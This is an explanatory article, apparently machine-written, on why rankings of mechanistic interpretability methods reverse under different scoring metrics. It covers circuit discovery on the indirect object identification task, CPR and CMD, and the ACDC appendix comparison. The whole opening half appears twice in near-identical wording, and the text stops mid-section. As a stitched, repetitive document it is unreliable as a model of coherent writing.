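# Rank reversals among interpretability methods under different scoring metrics

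## What is being ranked, and how a ranking can reverse

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal components. They have built many methods for this, often several for the same job. For example, half a dozen algorithms identify which components of a language model matter for a given task. Ranking these algorithms requires a score, and the order often depends on which score the researcher picks. A rank reversal occurs when method A scores above method B on one metric or in one setting and below it on another.

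Most of the vocabulary comes from the study of circuits, and one small task is enough to explain it.

### The model as a graph

The natural next word after the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and worked out much of how GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter language model from OpenAI, performs it.

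GPT-2 small is a transformer with 12 layers. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through the layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. Heads and MLPs read from a running total, the residual stream, and add their outputs to it. After the last layer, the model turns this total into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation.

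Since the outputs add up, the input to any component is a sum with one term for each earlier component. We can therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLPs, with an edge from each node to every later node that receives its output. Each edge is one term in one sum, so a researcher can change what one head receives from another while every other component that receives the same output still gets the original. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. But researchers divide the model at different levels of detail. Wang and colleagues treat a head at each token position as its own node, while others split each head into its query, key and value inputs, so "1% of the model" can mean different things in different papers.

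A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim carries out a task. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, and its core works roughly like this:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) bring that information to the end of the prompt, where it keeps attention away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the name that is left and copy "Mary" to the output.

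Two more groups of heads make the circuit harder to score. Negative name movers reduce the model's preference for the correct answer. Backup name movers contribute little until the ordinary name movers are disabled, and then replace them. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%.

### Ablation and faithfulness

To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and check whether the model still does the task. They disable each component or edge by ablation, which means replacing its activation so that it no longer carries the information under study. The replacement can be zero, the average activation over many prompts, or the activation on another prompt.

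That last option needs a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is the one above, on which the model does the task. The corrupted prompt is a matched input in which the task-relevant information is different. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. Resample ablation then runs the model on the clean prompt but feeds the edges outside the circuit their activations from the corrupted one. If $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ in the current run and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt, the input to node $v$ becomes

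$$\sum_u \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. With every edge in the circuit this is the ordinary clean run, and with none it is the corrupted run. What the two prompts share (the grammar, the store, the drink) survives the ablation, and the fact that "John" occurs twice does not.

The last step is to compare outputs. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and it leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. KL divergence compares the full model's whole output distribution, $P$, with the circuit's, $Q$: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

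Faithfulness is how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small. When they mean-ablated everything else they studied, their circuit's score differed from that by 0.46. This is the source of the often-repeated statement that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues put such scores on a common scale, $(m - b')/(b - b')$, where $m$ is the circuit's score, $b$ is the full model's score on clean prompts and $b'$ is its score on corrupted ones. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on clean prompts, and 0 means it does no better than the full model does on corrupted prompts.

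Those are scores for one circuit, and a method can usually return circuits of any size on request. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore compute a normalized faithfulness $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarize the curve in two ways:

- CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, $\int f\,dk$, where $k$ is the fraction of edges in the circuit. Higher is better.
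- CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, $\int |1 - f|\,dk$. Lower is better.

CPR and CMD would be interchangeable if $f$ never went above 1. But it can, because a circuit that leaves out the negative name movers can promote "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. Suppose that at some size one method returns a circuit with $f = 0.95$ and another returns one with $f = 1.30$. The second is better by CPR's criterion (1.30 against 0.95), while the first is better by CMD's (0.05 away from the model, against 0.30). Mueller and colleagues keep both metrics because they serve different purposes. CPR suits a search for the components that promote a behaviour, and CMD suits an attempt to explain everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hurt performance.

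Researchers can also score a circuit without running it if they have a reference circuit, either known by construction or found in earlier work. They check which of the reference circuit's edges the method recovered. The usual summary is AUROC, the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, which here measures how well the method ranks reference edges above all others. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

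### How the circuit methods work

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a greedy search that starts from the full graph $G$ and works backwards from the output. At each node, ACDC ablates the incoming edges one at a time and permanently deletes an edge if ablating it raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold $\tau$. A larger $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. Another measure, such as logit difference, can replace KL divergence. ACDC runs the model again for every edge it considers, and its result can depend on the order in which it visits the edges.

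Mask learning replaces the search with training. In the formula above, $i_{uv}$ was either 0 or 1. If it can also take any value in between, gradient descent can adjust all the edges together, using a loss with one term for staying close to the full model and another for keeping few edges. Subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush designed in 2021 to go with a linguistic probe, learns such a mask over components. Conmy and colleagues removed the probe and made the mask interpolate between clean and corrupted activations. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) learn the mask over edges, then round it to 0 or 1 at the end.

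Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), is also a mask method. For each edge, it stores an estimated probability $\theta$ that the edge belongs in the best circuit. At each training step, it usually sets the edge fully on or fully off, but with probability $\theta(1-\theta)$ it draws a random intermediate value. The gradients from these draws update $\theta$. Edges with $\theta$ near 0.5, whose status is least certain, therefore get intermediate values most often.

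Head importance scoring (HISP) comes from work by Michel, Levy and Neubig on removing unnecessary attention heads. In the version adapted by Conmy and colleagues, each component's change in activation between clean and corrupted prompts is multiplied by the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation. The component's score is the absolute value of this product, averaged over prompts. The circuit consists of the $k$ highest-scoring components and every edge between them, because HISP does not score edges individually.

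Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies nearly the same arithmetic to edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of ablating an edge as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

which is the size of the change times the slope of the loss $L$ at the receiving node $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield this number for every edge in the model. The price is accuracy, since a slope at one point says little about a curve. On a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the estimates and the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). Plain EAP also can't use KL divergence as its loss: on the clean prompt the unablated model has a divergence of exactly zero from itself, which is a minimum, so the slope is zero for every edge.

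EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) fixes both problems. Hanna and colleagues average the gradient over several points on the straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs. An edge whose gradient is zero at the clean input can then still get a nonzero score, and KL divergence becomes usable. They found that five points were enough.

### Other methods that researchers rank

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations, such as which of the two names in the IOI prompt is the subject. The obvious score for a probe is its accuracy on held-out inputs, but high accuracy shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may not use it.

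A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The unit for each direction is called a latent. Researchers hope that single latents correspond to single concepts more often than single neurons do. They can score an SAE on how well its latents match single concepts, how accurately the sum reproduces the original vector, or how few latents it needs.

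An automated explanation is a short text, written by a language model, that describes what makes a neuron or latent active. A common test measures how well another model can predict the activations from this text.

### The testbeds

Tracr, by Lindner and colleagues, is a compiler that takes a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and produces the weights of a transformer with a few layers that executes the program. The person who compiled the model therefore knows which edges the computation uses. Tests of circuit discovery often use two programs, one that computes the proportion of x's so far in a sequence and one that reverses a list. Compiled weights don't look much like trained ones, so a method's success on a Tracr model is fairly weak evidence that it will work on GPT-2.

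InterpBench, from Gupta and colleagues in 2024, partly closes that gap. Its models are trained under constraints that make them implement a circuit known in advance. Mueller and colleagues trained such a model for IOI and can report AUROC on it because they know its true edges.

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, has two tracks. The circuit localization track scores circuits by CPR and CMD, plus AUROC on the InterpBench-style model. The causal variable localization track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. The test uses an interchange intervention. Researchers run the model on 17 + 25, overwrite the supposed location of the carry with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, and check whether the answer changes from 42 to 32, as it should if the location is correct.

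Both tracks use IOI, two-digit arithmetic, a synthetic multiple-choice task about object colours, and the ARC school science questions. The baseline models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not every model can do every task. MIB specifies the corrupted prompt for each clean one and keeps a private test set, which removes two easy ways for comparisons to become inconsistent.

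SAEBench (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by scoring each one on several metrics, including reconstruction, the interpretability of its latents and usefulness in practical tasks. An SAE can therefore rank first on one metric and much lower on another. Some of the score differences between SAEs may also be too small to trust.

### Three sources of a reversal

Some reversals happen because two metrics measure different things. In the original IOI paper, Wang and colleagues compared their full circuit with a naive one that left out the backup and negative name movers. They called the two comparable on faithfulness, though the naive circuit's gap from the model was smaller (0.1, against 0.46). They then tested completeness by disabling the same set of heads in the circuit and in the model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. When the name movers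 are disabled, the model can still use its backups, but the naive circuit has none. The full circuit was clearly better on this test when they disabled random sets or whole classes of heads, but both circuits did badly when they searched for the most damaging set. Testing more prompts would not settle which circuit is better, because faithfulness and completeness are different properties and the circuits differ in both.

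A ranking can also reverse when the metric stays the same but the conditions change. MIB includes a slow baseline, edge activation patching, that ablates every edge in turn and records the exact effect that EAP only approximates. On IOI with GPT-2 small, it has the best CMD of any method, 0.02. On the same task with Qwen-2.5, its CMD is 0.49, far behind plain EAP at 0.15 (both with resample ablation). Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because they could run the baseline on fewer prompts, and that effects measured one edge at a time may predict poorly what happens when many edges are ablated at once. Changing a setting inside the methods can also reverse their ranking. ACDC recovers the IOI reference circuit better than HISP when both use KL divergence, but worse when both use logit difference.

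Noise can also reverse a ranking. Exact patching leads the same MIB column with 0.02, while EAP, both variants of EAP-IG, and UGS all score 0.03 in their best configurations. These scores differ by only one in the last printed digit, and I would not expect anyone to choose a method based on that.

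## What is being ranked, and how a ranking can reverse

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior in terms of its internal components. Researchers have built many methods for this, often several for the same job. For example, half a dozen algorithms take a language model and a task and return the components that matter for the task. Researchers need a score to compare these algorithms, and the ranking often depends on which score they choose. A rank reversal occurs when method A scores above method B on one metric or in one setting, but below it on another metric or in another setting.

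Most of the vocabulary comes from the study of circuits, and one small task is enough to explain it.

### The model as a graph

Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter language model from OpenAI, performs it.

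GPT-2 small is a transformer that splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Heads and MLPs read from a running total, called the residual stream, and add their outputs to it. After the last layer, the model turns this total into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation.

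Because the outputs add up, the input to any component is a sum with one term for each earlier component. We can therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLPs, with an edge from each node to every later node that reads its output. Each edge is one term in one sum, so a researcher can change what one head receives from another while every other component that reads that output still gets the original. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. Wang and colleagues treat a head at each token position as its own node, while others split each head into its query, key and value inputs, so "1% of the model" can mean different things in different papers.

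A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim carries out a task. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, and its core works roughly like this:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) bring that information to the end of the prompt, where it keeps attention away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the name that is left and copy "Mary" to the output.

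Two more groups of heads make the circuit harder to score. Negative name movers make the correct answer less likely. Backup name movers do not normally move "Mary" to the output, but they take over when the ordinary name movers are disabled. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the ordinary name movers at once, the preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%.

### Ablation and faithfulness

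To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and check whether the model still does the task. They disable a component or edge by ablation, which means replacing its activation so that it no longer carries the information under study. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt.

That last option needs a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is the one above, on which the model does the task. The corrupted prompt is a matched input in which the task-relevant information is different. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. Resample ablation then runs the model on the clean prompt but feeds the edges outside the circuit their activations from the corrupted one. If $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ in the current run and $z'_u$ its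 output on the corrupted prompt, the input to node $v$ becomes

$$\sum_u \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. With every edge in the circuit this is the ordinary clean run, and with none it is equivalent to the corrupted run. What the two prompts share (the grammar, the store, the drink) survives the ablation, and the fact that "John" occurs twice does not.

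The last step is to compare outputs. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and it leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. KL divergence compares whole output distributions: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$, where $P$ comes from the full model and $Q$ from the circuit. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

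Faithfulness measures how closely the model's output matches the full model's when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small. When they mean-ablated the heads outside their circuit, the difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of the full model's value. Hanna and colleagues normalize such scores as $(m - b')/(b - b')$, where $m$ is the circuit's score, $b$ is the full model's score on clean prompts and $b'$ is its score on corrupted ones. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on clean prompts, and 0 means it does no better than the full model on corrupted ones.

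Those are scores for one circuit, and a method can usually return circuits of many sizes. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore compute a normalized faithfulness $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarize the curve in two ways:

- CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, $\int f\,dk$, where $k$ is the fraction of edges in the circuit. Higher is better.
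- CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, $\int |1 - f|\,dk$. Lower is better.

CPR and CMD would be interchangeable if $f$ never went above 1. But $f$ can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out the negative name movers, because the circuit can then favour "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. Suppose that at some size one method returns a circuit with $f = 0.95$ and another returns one with $f = 1.30$. At that size, the second circuit is better under CPR but worse under CMD, because its $f$ is 0.30 away from the full model's value of 1 and the first circuit's is only 0.05 away. Mueller and colleagues keep both scores because CPR suits a search for the components that promote a behaviour, while CMD suits an attempt to explain everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hurt performance.

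Researchers can also score a circuit without running it when they have a reference circuit, either because someone built the model around it or because earlier researchers found it. They check which of the reference circuit's edges the method recovered. The usual summary is AUROC, the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, which measures how well the method ranks reference edges above all others. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

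### How the circuit methods work

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), is a greedy search that starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, ACDC ablates the incoming edges one at a time and permanently deletes an edge if ablating it raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold $\tau$. A larger $\tau$ generally gives a smaller circuit. ACDC can also use another measure in place of KL divergence, such as logit difference. The search runs the model again for every edge it considers, and its result can depend on the order in which it visits the edges.

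Mask learning replaces the search with training. It lets $i_{uv}$, which was either 0 or 1 in the formula above, take any value in between, so gradient descent can adjust all the edges together. The loss has one term for staying close to the full model and another for keeping few edges. Subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush designed in 2021 to go with a linguistic probe, learns such a mask over components. Conmy and colleagues removed the probe and made the mask interpolate between clean and corrupted activations. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, learn the mask over edges instead, then round its values to 0 or 1.

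*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) presents another mask method, uniform gradient sampling (UGS). For each edge, UGS stores an estimated probability $\theta$ that the edge belongs in the best circuit. At every training step, it draws a random intermediate value for the edge with probability $\theta(1-\theta)$ and otherwise sets the edge fully on or fully off. The gradients from the intermediate draws update $\theta$. UGS therefore samples intermediate values most often for edges whose status is still uncertain.

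Head importance scoring (HISP) comes from work by Michel, Levy and Neubig on removing superfluous attention heads. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to score each component by multiplying the change in its activation between clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation, then averaging the absolute value of this product over prompts. The circuit consists of the $k$ highest-scoring components and, because HISP doesn't score edges individually, every edge between them.

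Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies nearly the same arithmetic to edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of ablating an edge as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

which is the change in activation times the slope of the loss $L$ at the receiving node $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield this number for every edge in the model. The price is accuracy, since the slope at one point can be a poor guide to the rest of a curve. On a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found only a fairly weak correlation between the estimates and the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). Plain EAP also can't use KL divergence as its loss: on the clean prompt the unablated model has a divergence of exactly zero from itself, which is a minimum, so the slope is zero for every edge.

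EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) addresses both problems. Hanna and colleagues average the gradient over several points on the straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs. An edge with a flat slope at the clean input can therefore still get a nonzero score, and KL divergence becomes usable. They found that five points were enough.

### Other methods that researchers rank

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations, such as which of the two names in the IOI prompt is the subject. The obvious score for a probe is its accuracy on held-out inputs, but high accuracy shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may not use it.

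A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The unit for each direction is called a latent. Researchers hope that single latents correspond to single concepts more often than single neurons do. They can score an SAE on how well its latents match single concepts, how closely the sum reproduces the original vector, or how few latents it needs.

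An automated explanation is a short text in which a language model describes what makes a neuron or latent active. A common test is to give the text to another model and measure how well that model predicts the activations.

### The testbeds

Tracr, by Lindner and colleagues, compiles a program written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, into the weights of a transformer with a few layers that executes the program. The person who compiled the model therefore knows which edges the computation uses. Tests of circuit discovery repeatedly use two of these programs, one that computes the proportion of x's so far in a sequence and one that reverses a list. Compiled weights don't look much like trained ones, so a method's success on a Tracr model is fairly weak evidence that it will work on GPT-2.

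InterpBench, from Gupta and colleagues in 2024, partly closes that gap. Its models are trained under constraints that make them implement a circuit the designers chose. Mueller and colleagues trained such a model for IOI, and they can report AUROC on it because they know its true edges.

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, has two tracks. The circuit localization track scores circuits by CPR and CMD, plus AUROC on the InterpBench-style model. The causal variable localization track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. It does this with an interchange intervention, which runs the model on 17 + 25 but overwrites the supposed location of the carry with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If the location is correct, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

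The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, a synthetic multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and ARC's grade-school science questions. The baseline models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not every model can do every task. MIB specifies the corrupted prompts for each clean prompt and keeps a test set private, which removes two of the easier ways for comparisons to become inconsistent.

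SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on several metrics, including reconstruction, the interpretability of latents and usefulness in practical tasks. An SAE can therefore rank first on one metric and much lower on another, though some of the differences between SAEs' scores may be too small to trust.

### Three sources of a reversal

Some reversals happen because two metrics measure different things. In an early example from work on IOI, Wang and colleagues compared their full circuit with a naive one that lacked the backup and negative name movers. They report a faithfulness score of 0.1 for the naive circuit (lower is better) and call this comparable to the full circuit, whose gap from the model was 0.46. If anything, the naive circuit scored better. They then tested completeness by disabling the same set of heads in the circuit and in the model and checking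 whether the two still behaved alike. With the name movers disabled, the model can still use its backups, but the naive circuit has none. The full circuit was clearly better on this test, at least when the researchers disabled random sets or whole classes of heads; both circuits did badly on the most damaging sets the researchers could find. Testing more prompts would not settle which circuit is better, because faithfulness and completeness are separate properties.

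In other cases the metric stays the same and the conditions change. MIB includes a slow baseline, edge activation patching, which ablates every edge in turn to measure exactly the effect that EAP approximates. On IOI with GPT-2 small, it has the best CMD of any method, 0.02. On IOI with Qwen-2.5, its CMD is 0.49, far worse than plain EAP's 0.15 (both with resample ablation). Mueller and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of prompts they could run for this method may partly explain the result, and that effects measured one edge at a time may poorly predict the effect of ablating many edges at once. Rankings can also depend on settings inside the methods. ACDC recovers the IOI reference circuit better than HISP when both use KL divergence, but worse when both use logit difference.

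Noise can also reverse a ranking. In the same MIB column where exact patching leads with 0.02, EAP, both variants of EAP-IG and UGS all score 0.03 in their best configurations. That is a difference of one in the last printed digit, too small to justify choosing one method over another. The amount of noise depends heavily on test size. On 50 prompts, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 50}$, almost 6 percentage points. On 36,000 prompts it is about 0.2 points. Bhaskar and colleagues use both sizes in a single paper, with 50 test examples for a one-template version of IOI and 36,084 for a version with 30 templates. Random seeds add further variation wherever a method involves training, as masks, probes and SAEs all do.

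Published numbers often mix these sources. For example, reported accuracies for GPT-2 small on IOI differ even before any interpretability method is applied. Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, counting the prompts on which "Mary" gets a higher logit than "John". Mueller and colleagues report 92%, counting what the model generates. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. The scoring rules and the prompts both vary, and the results span about 20 points, so a gap of a few points between methods from different papers means very little.

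How to handle a reversal when choosing a method depends on what caused it. Using more prompts and seeds reduces noise. If the methods were tested under different conditions, one can rerun both under the same ones, preferably conditions that resemble the intended use. If the metrics measure different things, no experiment will remove the disagreement, and the choice has to depend on the purpose. Someone who wants to find and weaken the heads behind an unwanted behaviour has reason to use CPR, while someone who wants a full account of how the model reaches its answers should use CMD and may choose a different method from the same results.

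Time and memory limits narrow the choice further. Mueller and colleagues could not run exact edge patching on Gemma-2 or Llama-3.1 because it took too long, or UGS because it needed too much memory. Anyone working with a model of that size has to take part of the ranking from smaller models. There is good reason to be wary of this, since exact patching fell in the ranking between GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5.

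## Choosing the output measure: KL divergence, logit difference and task loss

A comparison of circuit methods reduces the model's output to a number in two places. One measure is used during the search to decide which edges matter, and another is often used during evaluation to judge the resulting circuit. The two measures can differ. Hanna and colleagues, for example, run EAP-IG with KL divergence and then score its circuits by logit difference or another measure that suits the task. The choice of measure at either stage can change which method wins.

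### What each measure counts

Let $P$ be the full model's distribution over the next token and $Q$ the circuit's. KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$, compares them over the whole vocabulary, while logit difference needs only a correct answer $a$ and a chosen wrong answer $b$:

$$\mathrm{LD}(Q) = \ell_a - \ell_b = \log\frac{Q(a)}{Q(b)}$$

The second equality holds because the softmax divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same total, which cancels in the ratio. Logit difference therefore depends only on the ratio of two probabilities. Researchers usually report the proportion of logit difference recovered, calculated with the normalized faithfulness formula of Hanna and colleagues.

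Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, including the correct answer A and the wrong answer B. On the corrupted prompt, A and B are equally likely, so the logit difference is 0.

| | A | B | C | Logit difference recovered | KL from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 100% | 0 |
| Circuit 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 100% | 0.33 |
| Circuit 2 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 72% | 0.008 |

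Circuit 1 matches the model's logit difference because it keeps the ratio of A to B at three to one, but it moves so much probability to C that C becomes its most likely output. Circuit 2 gets the ratio slightly wrong, so it scores worse on logit difference, but all its probabilities are close to the model's and its KL divergence is more than forty times smaller than Circuit 1's.

Real circuits could fail the way circuit 1 does, since the heads that distinguish "Mary" from "John" may not be the ones that make a name the likely next token. Resample ablation partly protects against this, because a name is also likely to follow the corrupted prompt.

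Other tasks need other measures, which Conmy and colleagues group as task-specific metrics and label "loss" in their tables. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and any two-digit number above 17 is right. The usual measure for this task is probability difference, the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. For the compiled Tracr models, which output lists rather than distributions, they use squared error. In the three-token example, the probability of A minus that of B is 0.40 for the model, 0.20 for circuit 1 and 0.30 for circuit 2. Probability difference therefore favors circuit 2, as KL divergence does, although it uses the same two tokens as logit difference.

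### The ACDC comparison

The clearest published reversal is in an appendix to the 2023 paper on ACDC. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP twice on each task, once with KL divergence inside the search and once with the task's own measure. They kept the rest of the design fixed. They ablated activations by replacing them with those from corrupted prompts, varied each method's sparsity setting to get circuits of many sizes, and computed AUROC over edges against a reference circuit from earlier work. The reference circuits have 1,041 edges for IOI, 262 for greater-than and 37 for Docstring, a task in which a four-layer attention-only model completes a Python function's documentation.

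| Task | Measure inside the search | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Greater-than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-than | Probability difference | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Docstring | Logit difference | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

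On IOI the order turns over completely. Most of the movement comes from ACDC, which loses 0.28, and from subnetwork probing, which loses 0.12, while HISP gains only 0.05. On greater-than, ACDC drops from first place to below chance and the other two hardly move. Docstring shows no reversal. (In their text, Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC does better on Docstring with the task measure, though their table puts it 0.01 lower. The difference is too small to matter in either direction.)

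The reversal is smaller when methods are scored on nodes instead of edges. In the same table, the node AUROCs for IOI under KL divergence are 0.880 for ACDC, 0.842 for subnetwork probing and 0.668 for HISP. Under logit difference they are 0.777, 0.797 and 0.728. HISP comes last under both measures, and only ACDC and subnetwork probing swap places, with a gap of 0.02 under logit difference. A gap of that size is weak evidence because the IOI runs used 50 prompts from a single template. The fall in ACDC's edge score is much harder to attribute to noise.

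Results on Docstring may be stable because KL divergence and logit difference happen to agree there. Conmy and colleagues scored five Docstring circuits, three from ACDC and two that they built from the earlier manual analysis, and both measures gave the same order. From best to worst, the KL divergences are 0.33, 0.67, 0.83, 1.1 and 1.2. The logit differences of the same circuits are 0.58, 0.32, −0.62, −1.6 and −1.7, against 0.48 for the full model. The reference circuit ranks fourth on both measures, and on average it gives a wrong variable name a higher logit than the right one. On another task, in which a small model continues a repeated sequence, Conmy and colleagues searched for circuits using KL divergence and found much the same pattern whether they scored them by KL or by the task loss.

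### Why the search overshoots

ACDC's deletion rule shows what goes wrong on IOI. For any quantity $F$ that should be small, ACDC deletes an edge if $F(H_{\text{new}}) - F(H) < \tau$, where $H$ is the current subgraph and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the subgraph without that edge. To maximize logit difference, set $F = -\mathrm{LD}$. The rule becomes

$$\mathrm{LD}(H) - \mathrm{LD}(H_{\text{new}}) < \tau$$

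The negative name movers lower the logit difference, so cutting them off raises it. The left side is then negative, and ACDC removes the edge at any positive threshold. Consistent with this, Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC with logit difference did not find the negative name movers at any threshold, although they belong to the reference circuit. HISP does not have this problem because it takes the absolute value of each product, so a head with a strong harmful effect scores as high as one with an equally strong helpful effect. This probably explains part of HISP's steadiness.

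The reference circuit has only two negative name movers among its 26 heads, so they can hardly account for the whole drop. The larger problem is that a search for the highest logit difference can go past the model's own value. In one run of an early version of ACDC, Conmy and colleagues saw the subgraph's logit difference range from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the IOI circuit. Some small subgraphs exceeded 15, which makes them poor descriptions of the model because they favor the correct name far more strongly than it does.

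An obvious fix is to penalize the gap between the subgraph's logit difference and the model's, $|\mathrm{LD}(H) - \mathrm{LD}(G)|$, where $G$ is the full graph. Conmy and colleagues tried this and found it unstable. ACDC keeps a helpful edge when the subgraph's logit difference is below the model's, because deleting the edge would widen the gap, but removes the same edge when the logit difference is above the model's, because deleting it narrows the gap. Whether an edge survives therefore depends on which edges the search deleted earlier. They also tried deleting only edges that change the logit difference by a small amount in either direction, but on IOI this did worse than simply maximizing the logit difference.

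KL divergence avoids overshoot because it increases whenever the circuit's distribution moves away from the model's, including when the circuit becomes too confident in "Mary". Conmy and colleagues call it the least flawed of the measures they tried, which seems about right. At the threshold they used for their main IOI figure, ACDC returned nine heads, all in the reference circuit and none negative. The negative heads appeared only at a threshold about fourteen times lower, in a circuit of 443 edges that also included many heads outside the reference circuit. The reference circuit doesn't do especially well on KL divergence either. On their prompts, its KL divergence from the model is 0.44, and its logit difference is 3.24 against the model's 4.11.

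### Why KL divergence defeats first-order attribution

KL divergence suits ACDC, which measures the effect of each deletion directly, but not methods that estimate the effect from a gradient.

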